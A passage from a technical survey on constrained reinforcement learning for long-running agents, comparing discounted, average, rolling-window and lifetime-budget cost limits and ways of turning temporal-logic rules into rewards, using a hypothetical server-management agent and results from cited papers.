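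*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) explains its focus on average costs by noting that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on average cost, a point it credits to Agnihotri and colleagues. Their paper, *ACPO* (2023), introduced an algorithm that works with average cost directly. In a simple gathering task, it kept almost exactly to its cost limit and earned 52.5% more reward per step than constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm for discounted limits. It had more violations in two larger tasks. The algorithms differ in more than their cost criterion, so the experiments alone do not show how much harm discounting does, but the power controller example proves that the two limits differ. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which contains a later account of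 the same algorithm, adds that average-reward problems are harder to solve than discounted ones, which helps explain why discounting remains so common.

A limit on average cost has the opposite weakness. If an agent is over the cap for its first 100,000 steps and never again, its long-run average cost is 0. At one step a minute, that is almost ten weeks of continuous violation. The share of bad steps so far would still be 2.5% at step 4,000,000, more than seven years into the deployment. The discounted limit excludes this agent, because its discounted cost is almost 100.

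A monitor also can never report that an agent has broken a limit on average cost, because whatever the agent has done so far, it might incur no further cost and bring the average down to 0. The average is useless for runs that end, again because it doesn't depend on the costs of any finite stretch. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if an episode is modeled as an endless run in which nothing more happens after the last step, every policy has an average of 0.

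### The case against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is fundamentally unsuited to continuing tasks in which the agent has to approximate. They write about rewards, but a cost is a reward with the opposite sign.

The argument starts from what makes one policy better than another. In an episodic task, a policy has a single score, its expected total reward, which is enough to rank any two policies. With discounting, a policy has a separate value v(s) for each state s, the expected discounted reward from s onwards. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Comparing policies state by state gives only a *partial order*. One policy for the server agent may have a higher value when the disk is half empty and another when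 it is nearly full, and then neither counts as better.

This is not a problem if the agent can store a separate choice for each state, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best in every state. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent has to use a neural network or some other approximation, which can represent only some policies. These usually don't include the policy that is best in every state, and the partial order usually does not determine a best policy among them.

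One way to get a single score is to take a weighted average of the values. If the weights are the probabilities of starting in each state, the score depends mostly on the early part of the run, and a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again. The discounted version of Rule C has exactly this fault. Naik and colleagues consider it more meaningful to weight each state by the share of time that the agent spends there in the long run. But this brings back the average reward:

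average reward = (1 − γ) × long-run average of v(s).

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) derive the identity step by step in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*. Let J be the long-run average of v(s).

1. The value v(s) is the expected reward in state s plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
2. In the long run, the reward part averages out to the average reward.
3. The next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so its value also averages J.
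4. Therefore J = average reward + γJ, which gives J = average reward / (1 − γ).

Since this is true for every discount factor γ, an algorithm that maximised J would find the policy with the highest average reward. Common algorithms such as Q-learning instead choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately. Xu and colleagues explain that this need not maximise J, because the policy also determines how much time the agent spends in each state.

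Naik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two routes. Going left earns a reward of 1 at once, while going right earns a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose both routes return to the same choice after five steps. Going left forever then earns 0.2 per step and going right earns 0.4. With discounting, the later reward is worth only 2γ⁴ at the moment of choice, so the agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ > 0.841. (If one discounts the later reward by five steps instead of four, the threshold is 0.871.)

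A discount factor of 0.99 is far above either threshold, but the same problem still occurs with longer delays. To avoid one step over the cap now, the server agent would accept two such steps 69 or more steps later. If it keeps facing this choice and deciding this way, it doubles its rate of violations.

### Applying the discounted limit in every state

The identity also suggests repairing the discounted limit by requiring the expected discounted cost to be at most 2.5 from *every* state the agent visits. The long-run average of these values is then at most 2.5 too, so the average cost is at most 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025, as Rule C intends. The agent that goes over the cap permanently now violates the limit, because its discounted cost from step 500 onwards is 100. The agent with 100,000 bad steps at the start also violates it.

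Ma and colleagues train agents under a limit of this general kind, which must hold separately for each starting state from which the agent can meet it. In two Safety Gym tasks, they counted how many of 100 test episodes had dangerous actions on more than 10% of steps. Their method had 3 such episodes in one task and 8 in the other, while three algorithms that limit only the average over starting states had between 47 and 77. One of those three had an average rate of 9.8% in one task, just within the limit, but still exceeded the limit in 47 episodes. The new method was safer but earned the lowest reward in both tasks.

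For a continuing deployment, the condition would have to cover the states the agent reaches later as well as those it starts in. A limit on discounted cost also restricts bursts of violations. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 2.5, the agent may never plan to exceed the cap for three steps in a row. With γ = 0.999 and a limit of 25, it may plan 25 such steps in a row if it expects almost none for a long time after, which is much closer to the original rule.

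### Blackwell optimality and Veinott's criteria

Defenders of discounting can reply that γ only needs to be close enough to 1. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that in a model with finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal for every γ from a critical value up to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*, and it also achieves the highest average reward. In the example with two routes, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to go right, and the critical value is 0.841.

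Naik and colleagues accept this result but see two obstacles to using it. The critical value depends on how long the effects of an action take to appear, which the designer does not know beforehand. And most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) identifies a related problem in the theory behind two popular algorithms, TRPO and its constrained relative CPO. These algorithms change the policy in small steps, and a bound guarantees that a suitably chosen step does not make the policy worse. In TRPO's bound, the penalty for changing the policy contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Comparing average rewards requires multiplying the bound by 1 − γ, but the remaining penalty still grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross show that both algorithms' guarantees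 become meaningless in that limit, and they derive a new bound for average rewards.

Dewanto and Gallagher are more favourable to discounting. Discounting makes the standard method of computing values converge, it works without knowledge of which states can lead to which, and a lower γ makes some estimates less noisy. But they also warn that if γ is too close to 1, a computer with limited numerical precision may find a policy that is optimal only for the average reward, not Blackwell optimal.

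The difference between these two kinds of optimality matters because many policies can have the same average reward. In 1969, Arthur Veinott introduced a series of criteria that separate them. A policy π* is *n-discount optimal* if, for every other policy π and every state,

[v(π*) − v(π)] / (1 − γ)^n

has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1, where v is the discounted value.

- For n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, so only the average reward counts.
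- For n = 0, it also counts finite differences in the total. The agent with 100,000 bad steps at the start now ranks below an agent that never exceeds the cap, although both have an average cost of 0.
- For n = 1, timing can break a tie. If two agents each have 25 bad steps in total, the one that has them later ranks higher.

Higher values of n make ever finer distinctions, and Veinott showed that setting n to the number of states gives Blackwell optimality.

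When two policies have equal averages, these criteria address the complaint that averages ignore early losses. Otherwise they don't, so an agent with an average cost of 0.0199 still ranks above one with 0.02, even if it begins with a million steps over the cap. The criteria also only rank policies, so the company must still decide how many early violations to tolerate. Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle this either, because it concerns the best policy for a given reward. No fixed γ prevents the agent with the fragile power controller from satisfying a discounted limit.

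### Limits on rolling windows

A more direct fix is to specify which 1,000 steps Rule C refers to. Under a limit on every *rolling window*, at most 25 of any 1,000 consecutive steps may be over the cap, wherever the window begins. The agent that goes over the cap for good at step 500 breaks this rule at step 525, its 26th step over the cap. The agent with 100,000 bad steps at the start breaks it at step 25. The average cost can never exceed 0.025, because any long run divides into windows of 1,000 steps. Unlike the limits on expected cost, this rule is a safety property of a single run, so a monitor can detect every violation.

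The windows have to overlap. If the count restarted every 1,000 steps, the agent could be over the cap for the last 25 steps of one block and the first 25 of the next, which is 50 steps in a row.

*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) studies limits of this kind on an agent's choice of actions. Every overlapping window in the actual run has to comply, and later good behaviour cannot make up for a violation. The agent needs to know the other actions in the window to decide whether an action is allowed, so the paper adds the previous w − 1 actions to the state, where w is the length of the window. This turns the limit on the whole window into a limit on the next action alone.

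The server agent would need a record of which of the last 999 steps were over the cap. If it has just used up its allowance in a burst of 25 steps, it must stay under the cap for the next 975. It can follow the rule forever only if it remains in a control-invariant set of states, where the state includes this record. In the paper, the effect of each action on the window is known and certain. A server's power use also depends on its users, so the agent would have to keep part of its allowance in reserve.

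A longer window can allow longer bursts of violations without changing the long-run rate. Limits of one violation in any 40 steps, 25 in any 1,000 and 250 in any 10,000 all permit the same rate, but with one-minute steps, the longest burst they allow ranges from one minute to more than four hours.

### Lifetime budgets

In a rolling window, the agent regains its allowance as old violations drop out. A lifetime budget, such as the one in Castellano and colleagues' almost-sure constraint, never comes back. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn such a budget into something that ordinary learning algorithms can handle. Like Castellano and colleagues, they add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z(0) = d and changes at each step:

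z(t + 1) = (z(t) − c(t)) / γ

Here γ is the discount factor for the safety cost. They set it to 1 for their own method in all experiments, so each violation reduces z by its safety cost. While z is at least 0, the agent incurs the normal cost of its task. Once z is negative, the agent incurs an infinite cost at every step or, in practice, a large constant in its place.

The method wraps the training environment and leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. In tests on swinging up a pendulum, every agent trained this way with three standard algorithms stayed within its budget, whereas agents trained with conventional constrained methods sometimes exceeded theirs. In a harder Safety Gym task, a few runs still went over. An agent can also use a different budget from the one it trained with. Agents trained on a double pendulum with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of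 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that went over. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent in this task, it became overcautious and performed worse.

All these tests were episodic, so each reset restored the budget. If the server agent instead had 25 violations for its whole deployment and used them at the permitted rate of 2.5%, they would last 1,000 steps, or less than 17 hours. After that, it could never exceed the cap again without making z negative. With no reset to restore the budget, z would stay negative, and the agent would incur the same constant penalty at every step whatever it did. It would then have no incentive to look after the servers or avoid further violations.

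A safety discount factor γ below 1 opens the same loophole in a different way, because dividing by γ at each step makes any unspent budget grow. With γ = 0.99, the budget grows by about 1% per step, so an unused budget of 2.5 exceeds 100 by step 368, which is enough for the agent to be over the cap forever.

Yu and colleagues also add a number to the state, but theirs can recover after crossing its limit. Applied to Rule C, the number would rise by 0.975 with each step over the cap and fall by 0.025 with each step under it, and the agent would be penalized when the number rose above zero. This suits a limit on the average, since an agent that has exceeded the limit can bring its average back down by staying under the cap. However, steps under the cap also let the agent go over it later without penalty. After a million steps under the cap, the agent could spend more than 25,000 steps in a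 row over it before the penalty began.

The table compares four versions of Rule C, with γ = 0.99 for the discounted cost.

| When the agent is over the cap | Discounted cost (limit 2.5) | Average cost (limit 0.025) | Most in any 1,000 steps (limit 25) | Lifetime total (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 40th step | 2.04 | 0.025 | 25 | no end |
| First 25 steps of every 1,000 | 22.2 | 0.025 | 25 | no end |
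| First 25 steps, then never | 22.2 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Every step from 500 on | 0.66 | 1 | 1,000 | no end |
| First 100,000 steps, then never | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

### When the best policy stops being the best

Limits on expected cost, whether discounted or average, also combine everything that could happen in a run, including things the agent already knows will not happen. In 1996, Moshe Haviv published an example in which this leads to a strange decision. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses the example in detail.

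In the example, the expected share of steps in bad states must be at most 12.5%. From the start, the system moves to one of two places with equal probability. One is a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. The other is a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a region that pays $10 per step and has few bad states. Action b leads to a region that pays $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states. Once the system enters any of the three regions, it stays there.

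From the start, choosing b would give an expected share of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to choose a. But for an agent that starts in y, b has a share of 10%, which is within the limit, and gives twice the reward of a. The optimal policy from the start is therefore no longer optimal once the agent is in y. This conflicts with *Bellman's principle* that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan has reached. Most methods for solving Markov decision processes are based on this principle.

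Chong and colleagues show that a form of the principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The bad region uses up so much of the allowance that only 5% is left for y, since 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. With this tighter limit, a is the best choice in y. They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, because an agent in y has to make up for a misfortune it has already escaped.

The adjustment can also make a limit far too loose. In another of their examples, people want to keep their risk of going broke below 30%. They have a very small chance of winning the lottery, and after the draw they can either save their money or squander it. Because a win is so unlikely, what they do after winning hardly affects the overall risk. The optimal plan is to save after losing and squander everything after winning.

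Haviv proposed a *sample-path constraint*, which requires the share of bad steps to stay within the limit with probability 1. This forbids wasting the prize. However, no policy can satisfy it in the original example, because half of all runs end in the region where 20% of steps are bad. Chong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. If the 12.5% limit applies separately to each of the two regions that the agent can choose between, b is the best action both from the start and from y. The overall expected share of bad steps is then 15%, so a company that follows this advice has to accept more bad steps than it originally wanted.

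Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, keep the limit on expected cost but make the remaining allowance, or "risk-to-go", part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns an allowance to every possible next state, so that together these allowances stay within the current one. The agent's plan then remains optimal at every later step, given the allowance assigned to the state it has reached.

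They apply this to the lottery with a 10% chance of winning. Squandering makes bankruptcy certain after a win and 40% likely after a loss. Saving reduces those risks to 5% and 20%. They report that the agent should save in both cases, but under their own equations it should squander after a win and save after a loss. The overall risk would then be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, within the 30% limit, and the expected satisfaction would be 14 instead of 12. So carrying the allowance forward makes the plan consistent, but still allows certain bankruptcy after a win.

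A company with a single server agent has only one run. A rolling-window limit applies directly to that run, so what the agent may do next depends on its last 999 steps, not on outcomes that could have happened but didn't. But as with Haviv's sample-path constraint, no policy can guarantee that the limit will be met if events outside the agent's control can push power use over the cap more than 25 times in 1,000 steps.

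## Can a rule about endless behaviour be turned into a reward?

Many rules about endless behaviour can be turned into rewards, but the reward usually needs a memory of past events, and learning from it has weaker guarantees than learning from an ordinary reward. The limits on power use discussed so far are mostly sums or averages of costs, which a learning algorithm can handle directly. Rule B, that every alert must eventually get an answer, is about the order of events. To train an agent on it, developers need a reward whose highest-scoring policy is also the one most likely to keep the rule.

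### A rule judged at the end of an episode

An automaton with three states can track the earlier rule that the agent must make a backup and must not delete any logs before the first backup. It begins in *waiting*, then moves to *kept* if a backup comes first or to *broken* if a deletion does. It never leaves *kept* or *broken*.

The current state of the servers may not show whether a backup has ever happened, so a reward for keeping the rule can't depend on that state alone. The standard solution is to run the automaton alongside the environment and treat their two states as one, in a combined model called the *product*. For example, the product might be in the state (half full, waiting), where the disk is half full and the automaton is waiting. When the agent acts, the servers change with their usual probabilities, and the automaton moves according to the facts that hold. With 1,000 server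 states and three automaton states, the product has at most 3,000 states. A learning program doesn't need to build the product in advance or know the probabilities, because it only has to track the automaton's current state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the *reward machine*, an automaton that also outputs rewards, in 2018. It has a finite set of states, a function that picks the next state and a function that sets the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that each state represents how far the agent has got with its task. The reward then depends only on the current transition in the product, so the Markov assumption holds again and standard algorithms apply. According to *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026), a policy earns the same average reward in the product as under the original,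 history-dependent reward.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the usual method for finite traces, which is to translate an LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton and give a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. Rewarding every step can favour an agent that breaks the rule. Rule B needs two states, "no alert open", which is accepting, and "alert open". In a 1,000-step trace, an agent that answers every alert at once but misses one that arrives at the last step gets a total reward of 999, although it breaks Rule B. An agent that leaves an alert from step 1 open until it answers at step 1,000 keeps the rule but gets only 1. If the reward is given only at the last step, the expected reward equals the probability of keeping the rule, but an endless run has no last step.

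For safety rules, Adalat and Belardinelli add that once the agent breaks the rule, the reward should stay at a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the trace. Otherwise a self-driving car could run a red light and still finish with a good score. The fixed reward discourages violations in an episode. But in a continuing deployment the trace never ends, so an agent that has broken Rule A once gets the same reward whatever it does afterwards, as with the earlier overspent lifetime budget.

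### A rule that needs an accepting state infinitely often

On an endless run, the two-state automaton for Rule B works as a Büchi automaton, because the agent follows the rule exactly when the automaton visits its accepting state, "no alert open", infinitely often.

Some rules also require the automaton to guess. For "after a settling-in period, power use stays under the cap", it has to guess when that period is over, and the guess was wrong if a later step exceeds the cap. In the product, the guess becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but does not affect the servers. Guessing well might require knowledge of the future, so researchers use a restricted kind of automaton called *good for MDPs*. With these automata, an agent that knows only the past can still achieve the best possible probability of keeping the rule. Every *omega-regular* rule (one that a Büchi automaton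 can recognise) has an automaton of this kind, and all LTL rules are omega-regular.

The remaining step is to replace "infinitely often" with a number. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, use a method with two discount factors. An accepting state pays 1 − β and the agent discounts everything after it by β. All other states pay nothing and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1. If γ is almost 1, an agent that visits accepting states forever collects about

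(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1,

while an agent that makes only n visits collects about 1 − β^n, which goes to zero as β approaches 1. The expected total therefore approaches the probability of keeping the rule as both factors approach 1, provided that γ does so faster.

With any fixed factors, however, the reward can favour the wrong policy. Let β = 0.99 and γ = 0.999999, and suppose backups must never stop. The server agent makes a backup every 100 steps and can use either an old system, which will wear out after 500 backups, or a new one, which has a 1% chance of failing at once and otherwise lasts forever. The old system scores 0.984 and the new one 0.980, so the agent chooses a system that is certain to break the rule over one that keeps it with 99% probability. Factors closer to 1 would reverse this choice, but the designer would have to know how long the old system lasts. In *Learning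 Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) makes the same complaint about existing methods with optimality guarantees. It is unclear in practice how to choose the settings on which the guarantee depends, and the methods also need many samples.

### Why a fixed discount factor fails

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the problem is general. An *optimality-preserving translation* takes the states, actions, facts and rule, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a reward. Whatever the probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward must also maximise the probability of keeping the rule. They show that no such translation to a reward machine with a fixed discount factor exists, even for a simple reachability rule ("eventually b") or a simple safety rule.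 The result still holds if the reward can depend on the whole history.

Rule A shows why. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until the disk is full and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.99. It can reorganise the disk now, which has a 1% chance of filling it and otherwise makes it safe forever. Or it can leave the disk alone, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that it fills at each step. The expected discounted reward is 99.0 for reorganising the disk and 99.9 for leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone and is certain to break Rule A eventually. As with the fragile power controller, a larger γ would fix this case, but the problem would remain in cases where the risk per step is small enough.

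Average reward solves this case. With the same rewards, reorganising averages 0.99 and leaving things alone averages 0. In general, the average equals the probability of keeping Rule A forever. Alur and colleagues use this construction to show that safety and reachability rules have optimality-preserving translations to average reward.

### The petrol station

An average ignores any finite stretch of a run, so a plain reward function, which depends only on the current transition, cannot express rules about one-off events. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can drive on or turn into the station, from which it returns to the road.

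1. A car that follows the rule drives for a while, visits the station once and then drives on the road forever.
2. Its average reward is therefore the reward r for one step of driving on.
3. A car that never visits the station also has an average reward of r.
4. So if the car that follows the rule has the highest possible average, so does the one that breaks it.

This argument works for any reward function, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly. A reward machine with three states solves the problem. The states stand for no visits, one visit and more than one visit, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state. A car that visits exactly once therefore has an average reward of 1, while a car that never visits or visits again has an average of 0.

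Le and colleagues then prove that reward machines are enough for every omega-regular rule under average reward. This seems to conflict with a theorem by Alur and colleagues that no *abstract* reward machine works for "backups never stop". An abstract machine's only input at each step is whether a backup happens, and the same machine has to work in every environment.

Suppose such a machine gives a reward of 1 for each backup. A plan that backs up every 1,000 steps forever earns an average of 0.001 per step. A plan with a 99% chance of backing up at every step forever and a 1% chance of never backing up earns an expected average of 0.99, even though it is less likely to keep the rule. A more complex machine has the same problem. It must give a higher average reward for constant backups than for none, by some fixed margin, but because it has only finitely many states, the average for sufficiently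 rare backups falls almost to the average for none.

Le and colleagues build their machine for one particular set of states and actions, which it takes as input. It can therefore reward the agent for following a suitable routine instead of for each backup. The construction uses *end components*, which are regions of the product where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. A run almost surely ends up in such a region and, if it satisfies the rule, in one that meets the acceptance condition. The machine fixes one action for each state, because an agent rewarded just for being in the region might be able to stay there without ever making a backup. An agent that follows the fixed actions meets the acceptance condition forever. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent complies and stops if the agent deviates. An agent whose routine includes one backup every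 1,000 steps therefore gets an average reward of 1 per step, which is the highest possible.

To find these regions, the machine needs a list of the possible transitions. If no list is available beforehand, it records every transition it observes and revises its routines as it finds more. This removes the need for prior knowledge but makes the machine exponentially large. With only 100 possible transitions, there are 2^100 sets of transitions that it might have observed.

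Le and colleagues also give a learning algorithm that works in rounds. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to an accuracy of 1/k, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal, but the algorithm does not indicate when it has reached that round.

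### Why no finite sample is enough

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions. The usual standard for learning guarantees is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. In every environment, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of keeping the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

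Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL rule is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the rule has been followed. "Make a backup within the first 100 steps" is finitary. Rules A and B are not finitary. Rule B with a 60-step deadline and Rule C over a rolling window aren't either, because a violation may still come after any number of steps. The versions that testers check in a 1,000-step episode are all finitary.

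The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the server has a faulty disk and the agent has two repair tools. In one environment, each use of tool 1 has a small probability p of permanently repairing the disk, and each use of tool 2 has the same probability of permanently destroying it. In the other environment, the tools' effects are swapped. In both, a tool use that neither repairs nor destroys the disk changes nothing. The rule is that the disk must eventually be repaired. An agent that always uses the right tool succeeds with probability 1, and one that always uses the wrong tool succeeds with probability 0.

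Until the agent sees a repair or a loss, it can only guess which tool is right. The probability of seeing either in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, 10,000 tries leave a 99% chance of having learned nothing. The proof gives a lower bound on the number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples is always enough. Resets don't help, and neither does a simulator that lets the algorithm try any action in any state. The safety rule "the disk is never destroyed" has the same problem.

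With a deadline, a wrong guess would matter very little. Over 1,000 steps with p at one in a million, either tool has only about a 0.1% chance of changing the disk. On an endless run, the same wrong guess determines whether the rule is kept. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary rule. For each one, they find a repeating pattern of events that keeps the rule (or breaks it) if it continues forever, but a particular change to the pattern at any time would reverse the result.

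They also ran existing algorithms on the original version of this problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. One earlier algorithm needs the user to supply the smallest transition probability in the model, and another needs the time until the system settles into a steady state. Castellano and colleagues' method for damage budgets also needed a lower limit on the transition probabilities. For a company's servers, such a limit would have to cover the rarest fault that matters, which is probably the one people know least about. An algorithm can also report the best error bound it has achieved, but that bound may be 1, which gives no information. The designer can instead replace the rule with a relaxed one, such as the version with two discount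 factors. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these relaxed rules are learnable for fixed settings, but the best policy for a relaxed rule may break the original, as in the example of the two backup systems.

### Rules that forgive any beginning

The algorithm of Le and colleagues relies on a simulator, and its product often contains states that the agent can't leave. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives a way for an agent to learn in one uninterrupted run. It works for a smaller class of rules, the *absolute liveness* properties, which meet the stricter definition of liveness that Alpern and Schneider rejected. If a trace satisfies such a rule, it still does after any finite prefix is added. In LTL, this means that a satisfiable φ of this kind is equivalent to F φ.

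"Make a first backup", "backups never stop" and "power use eventually settles under the cap" all qualify. Kazemi and colleagues think the class fits naturally with average reward, because adding a finite prefix doesn't change a long-run average either.

They also assume that the environment is *communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The best achievable probability of keeping an absolute liveness rule is then either 0 or 1. If the agent has any chance of keeping the rule, the product must contain a region where the agent can meet the acceptance condition forever. Because the environment is communicating, the agent can keep trying until it reaches that region, which it does with probability 1, and no earlier failure breaks the rule. Under Rule A, by contrast, if the disk has a 10% chance of filling up before the agent can act, the best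 achievable probability is at most 90%, however easily the agent can empty the disk afterwards.

#### Repairing the product

Average-reward algorithms with convergence guarantees generally need the model they run on to be communicating, and that model is the product. Kazemi and colleagues show that the product may fail this condition even when the environment meets it. Suppose the agent has to choose a main server and eventually stick with it, but may pick either of two:

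FG main1 ∨ FG ¬main1

Their automaton for this form of rule guesses which server the agent will settle on and enters a separate accepting state for each guess. It can never move from one of these states to the other, even if the agent switches servers, so a learner may spend the rest of its only run with an automaton that rejects everything the learner does.

Their repair adds an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the servers untouched. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, a negative reward c for each automaton reset, and 0 otherwise. The product is now communicating, because the agent can get from one product state to another by returning the servers to their initial state, then resetting the automaton, and then following any path from there to its destination.

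The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose every policy that keeps resetting does so on at least 1 step in 50. With c below −50, a policy that resets on a share p of steps has an average reward of at most

p × (−50) + (1 − p) × 1,

which is negative for any p of at least 1/50. A policy that eventually stops resetting has an average of at least 0, so it is better. After its last reset, an optimal policy meets the acceptance condition forever if any policy can. Everything before that reset is only a finite prefix, which an absolute liveness rule ignores.

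The argument covers policies that depend only on the current product state. An agent with unlimited memory could use server 1 for one step, switch away and reset, then use it for two steps, then three, and so on. It would never settle down, but its average reward would approach that of an agent that does. The required size of c also depends on the unknown environment, so the designer has to find it by trial and error, as with a discount factor. A penalty of 1 was enough in eight of the ten main test problems, but one needed 150.

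If the environment is only *weakly communicating*, it may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The method then works only for rules that are also unaffected by deleting a prefix of the run, such as "backups never stop". "Make a first backup" doesn't qualify, because the only chance to make one might come in a state the agent can never return to.

#### Experiments without resets

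Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two discounted ones. One was a 2020 version of the method with two discount factors, and the other, from 2019, replaces "infinitely often" with reaching an artificial target state. For each method and problem, they drew 200 combinations of settings and trained with each for 10 million steps without resetting the environment. On many problems, none of the 200 combinations worked for the discounted methods. The new method always had some combinations that led to a policy with a 100% chance of keeping the rule, though not all did.

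They then allowed the discounted methods to reset the environment and tuned all three by hand. All of them now found optimal policies. The table gives the training times in seconds for five of the ten problems.

| Problem | Product states | Average reward, no resets | Artificial target, with resets | Two discount factors, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
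| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three of the ten problems and the slowest on three others, including the two with the largest products. Learning without resets is therefore possible, but it may take longer as problems grow. The experiments are weaker evidence against discounting, because the discounted methods could not reset their automata during the long run and recovered once they could restart. A comparison in which every method could reset its automaton would show whether discounting or the lack of resets caused their poor results. The environments were all small, with at most 2,592 states, and Kazemi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

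#### Keeping a rule while doing another job

An agent usually has other work besides keeping a rule, so Kazemi and colleagues also look for the highest average reward among the policies most likely to keep the rule. Suppose the server agent must keep making backups forever but earns reward only while it isn't making one. If each backup takes two steps, an agent that works for k steps between backups earns an average reward of k/(k + 2). A larger k is always better, so no fixed schedule is optimal. The optimal agent lets the gaps between backups grow without limit.

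The method finds policies with finite memory that come as close to the optimum as the designer wants. At each step, with a small probability, the reward machine switches to a mode that gives lower rewards until the agent makes an accepting transition. In seven test problems, the learned policies followed their rules with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum in six problems and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

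Few companies would want backups to become less and less frequent. They could require at least one backup in every 1,000 steps, but that is a safety property, which the method doesn't cover.

### What absolute liveness leaves out

No safety property is an absolute liveness property, except the trivial one that every trace satisfies. If a finite prefix irreparably breaks a safety rule, adding it to the start of a trace that satisfies the rule produces a trace that violates it. Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting "eventually" in front of any rule φ makes it an absolute liveness property, as long as some trace satisfies φ. Doing this to the server agent's rules would greatly change what they require.

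| Original rule | With "eventually" in front | What the new version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | from some point on, the disk is never full | a full disk for the first 100,000 steps |
| Rule B, one answer for all open alerts | from some point on, every alert gets an answer | a last alert that stays open forever |
| Rule B, with a 60-step deadline | from some point on, every answer is on time | any finite number of late answers |
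| Rule C, over a rolling window | from some point on, every window is within the limit | any finite number of windows over the limit |

Rule B loses the least. The two versions are equivalent if alerts never stop arriving and each answer deals with every alert still open. But if each alert needs its own answer, the new version lets the agent ignore any finite number of them.

The penalised automaton reset would defeat the purpose of Rule A, because a company that forbids a full disk wants to prevent the first failure, and the reset would erase the record that the disk had once been full. The other reward for Rule A, 1 per step until the disk is full and 0 from then on, preserves the rule under average reward. But its machine can never leave the state "the disk has been full", so the product is not communicating. If the disk fills up while the agent is still learning, every later action earns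 0, and the agent can't learn anything more from the reward, even after it has emptied the disk.

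## Can an agent learn to keep its limits without being reset?

An agent can learn in one uninterrupted run to keep its average cost within a limit, if it can recover from every mistake. It will still exceed the limit while it learns, but theorems bound how much. In experiments with neural networks, however, algorithms that work well with resets often do badly without them.

### Regret and cumulative violation

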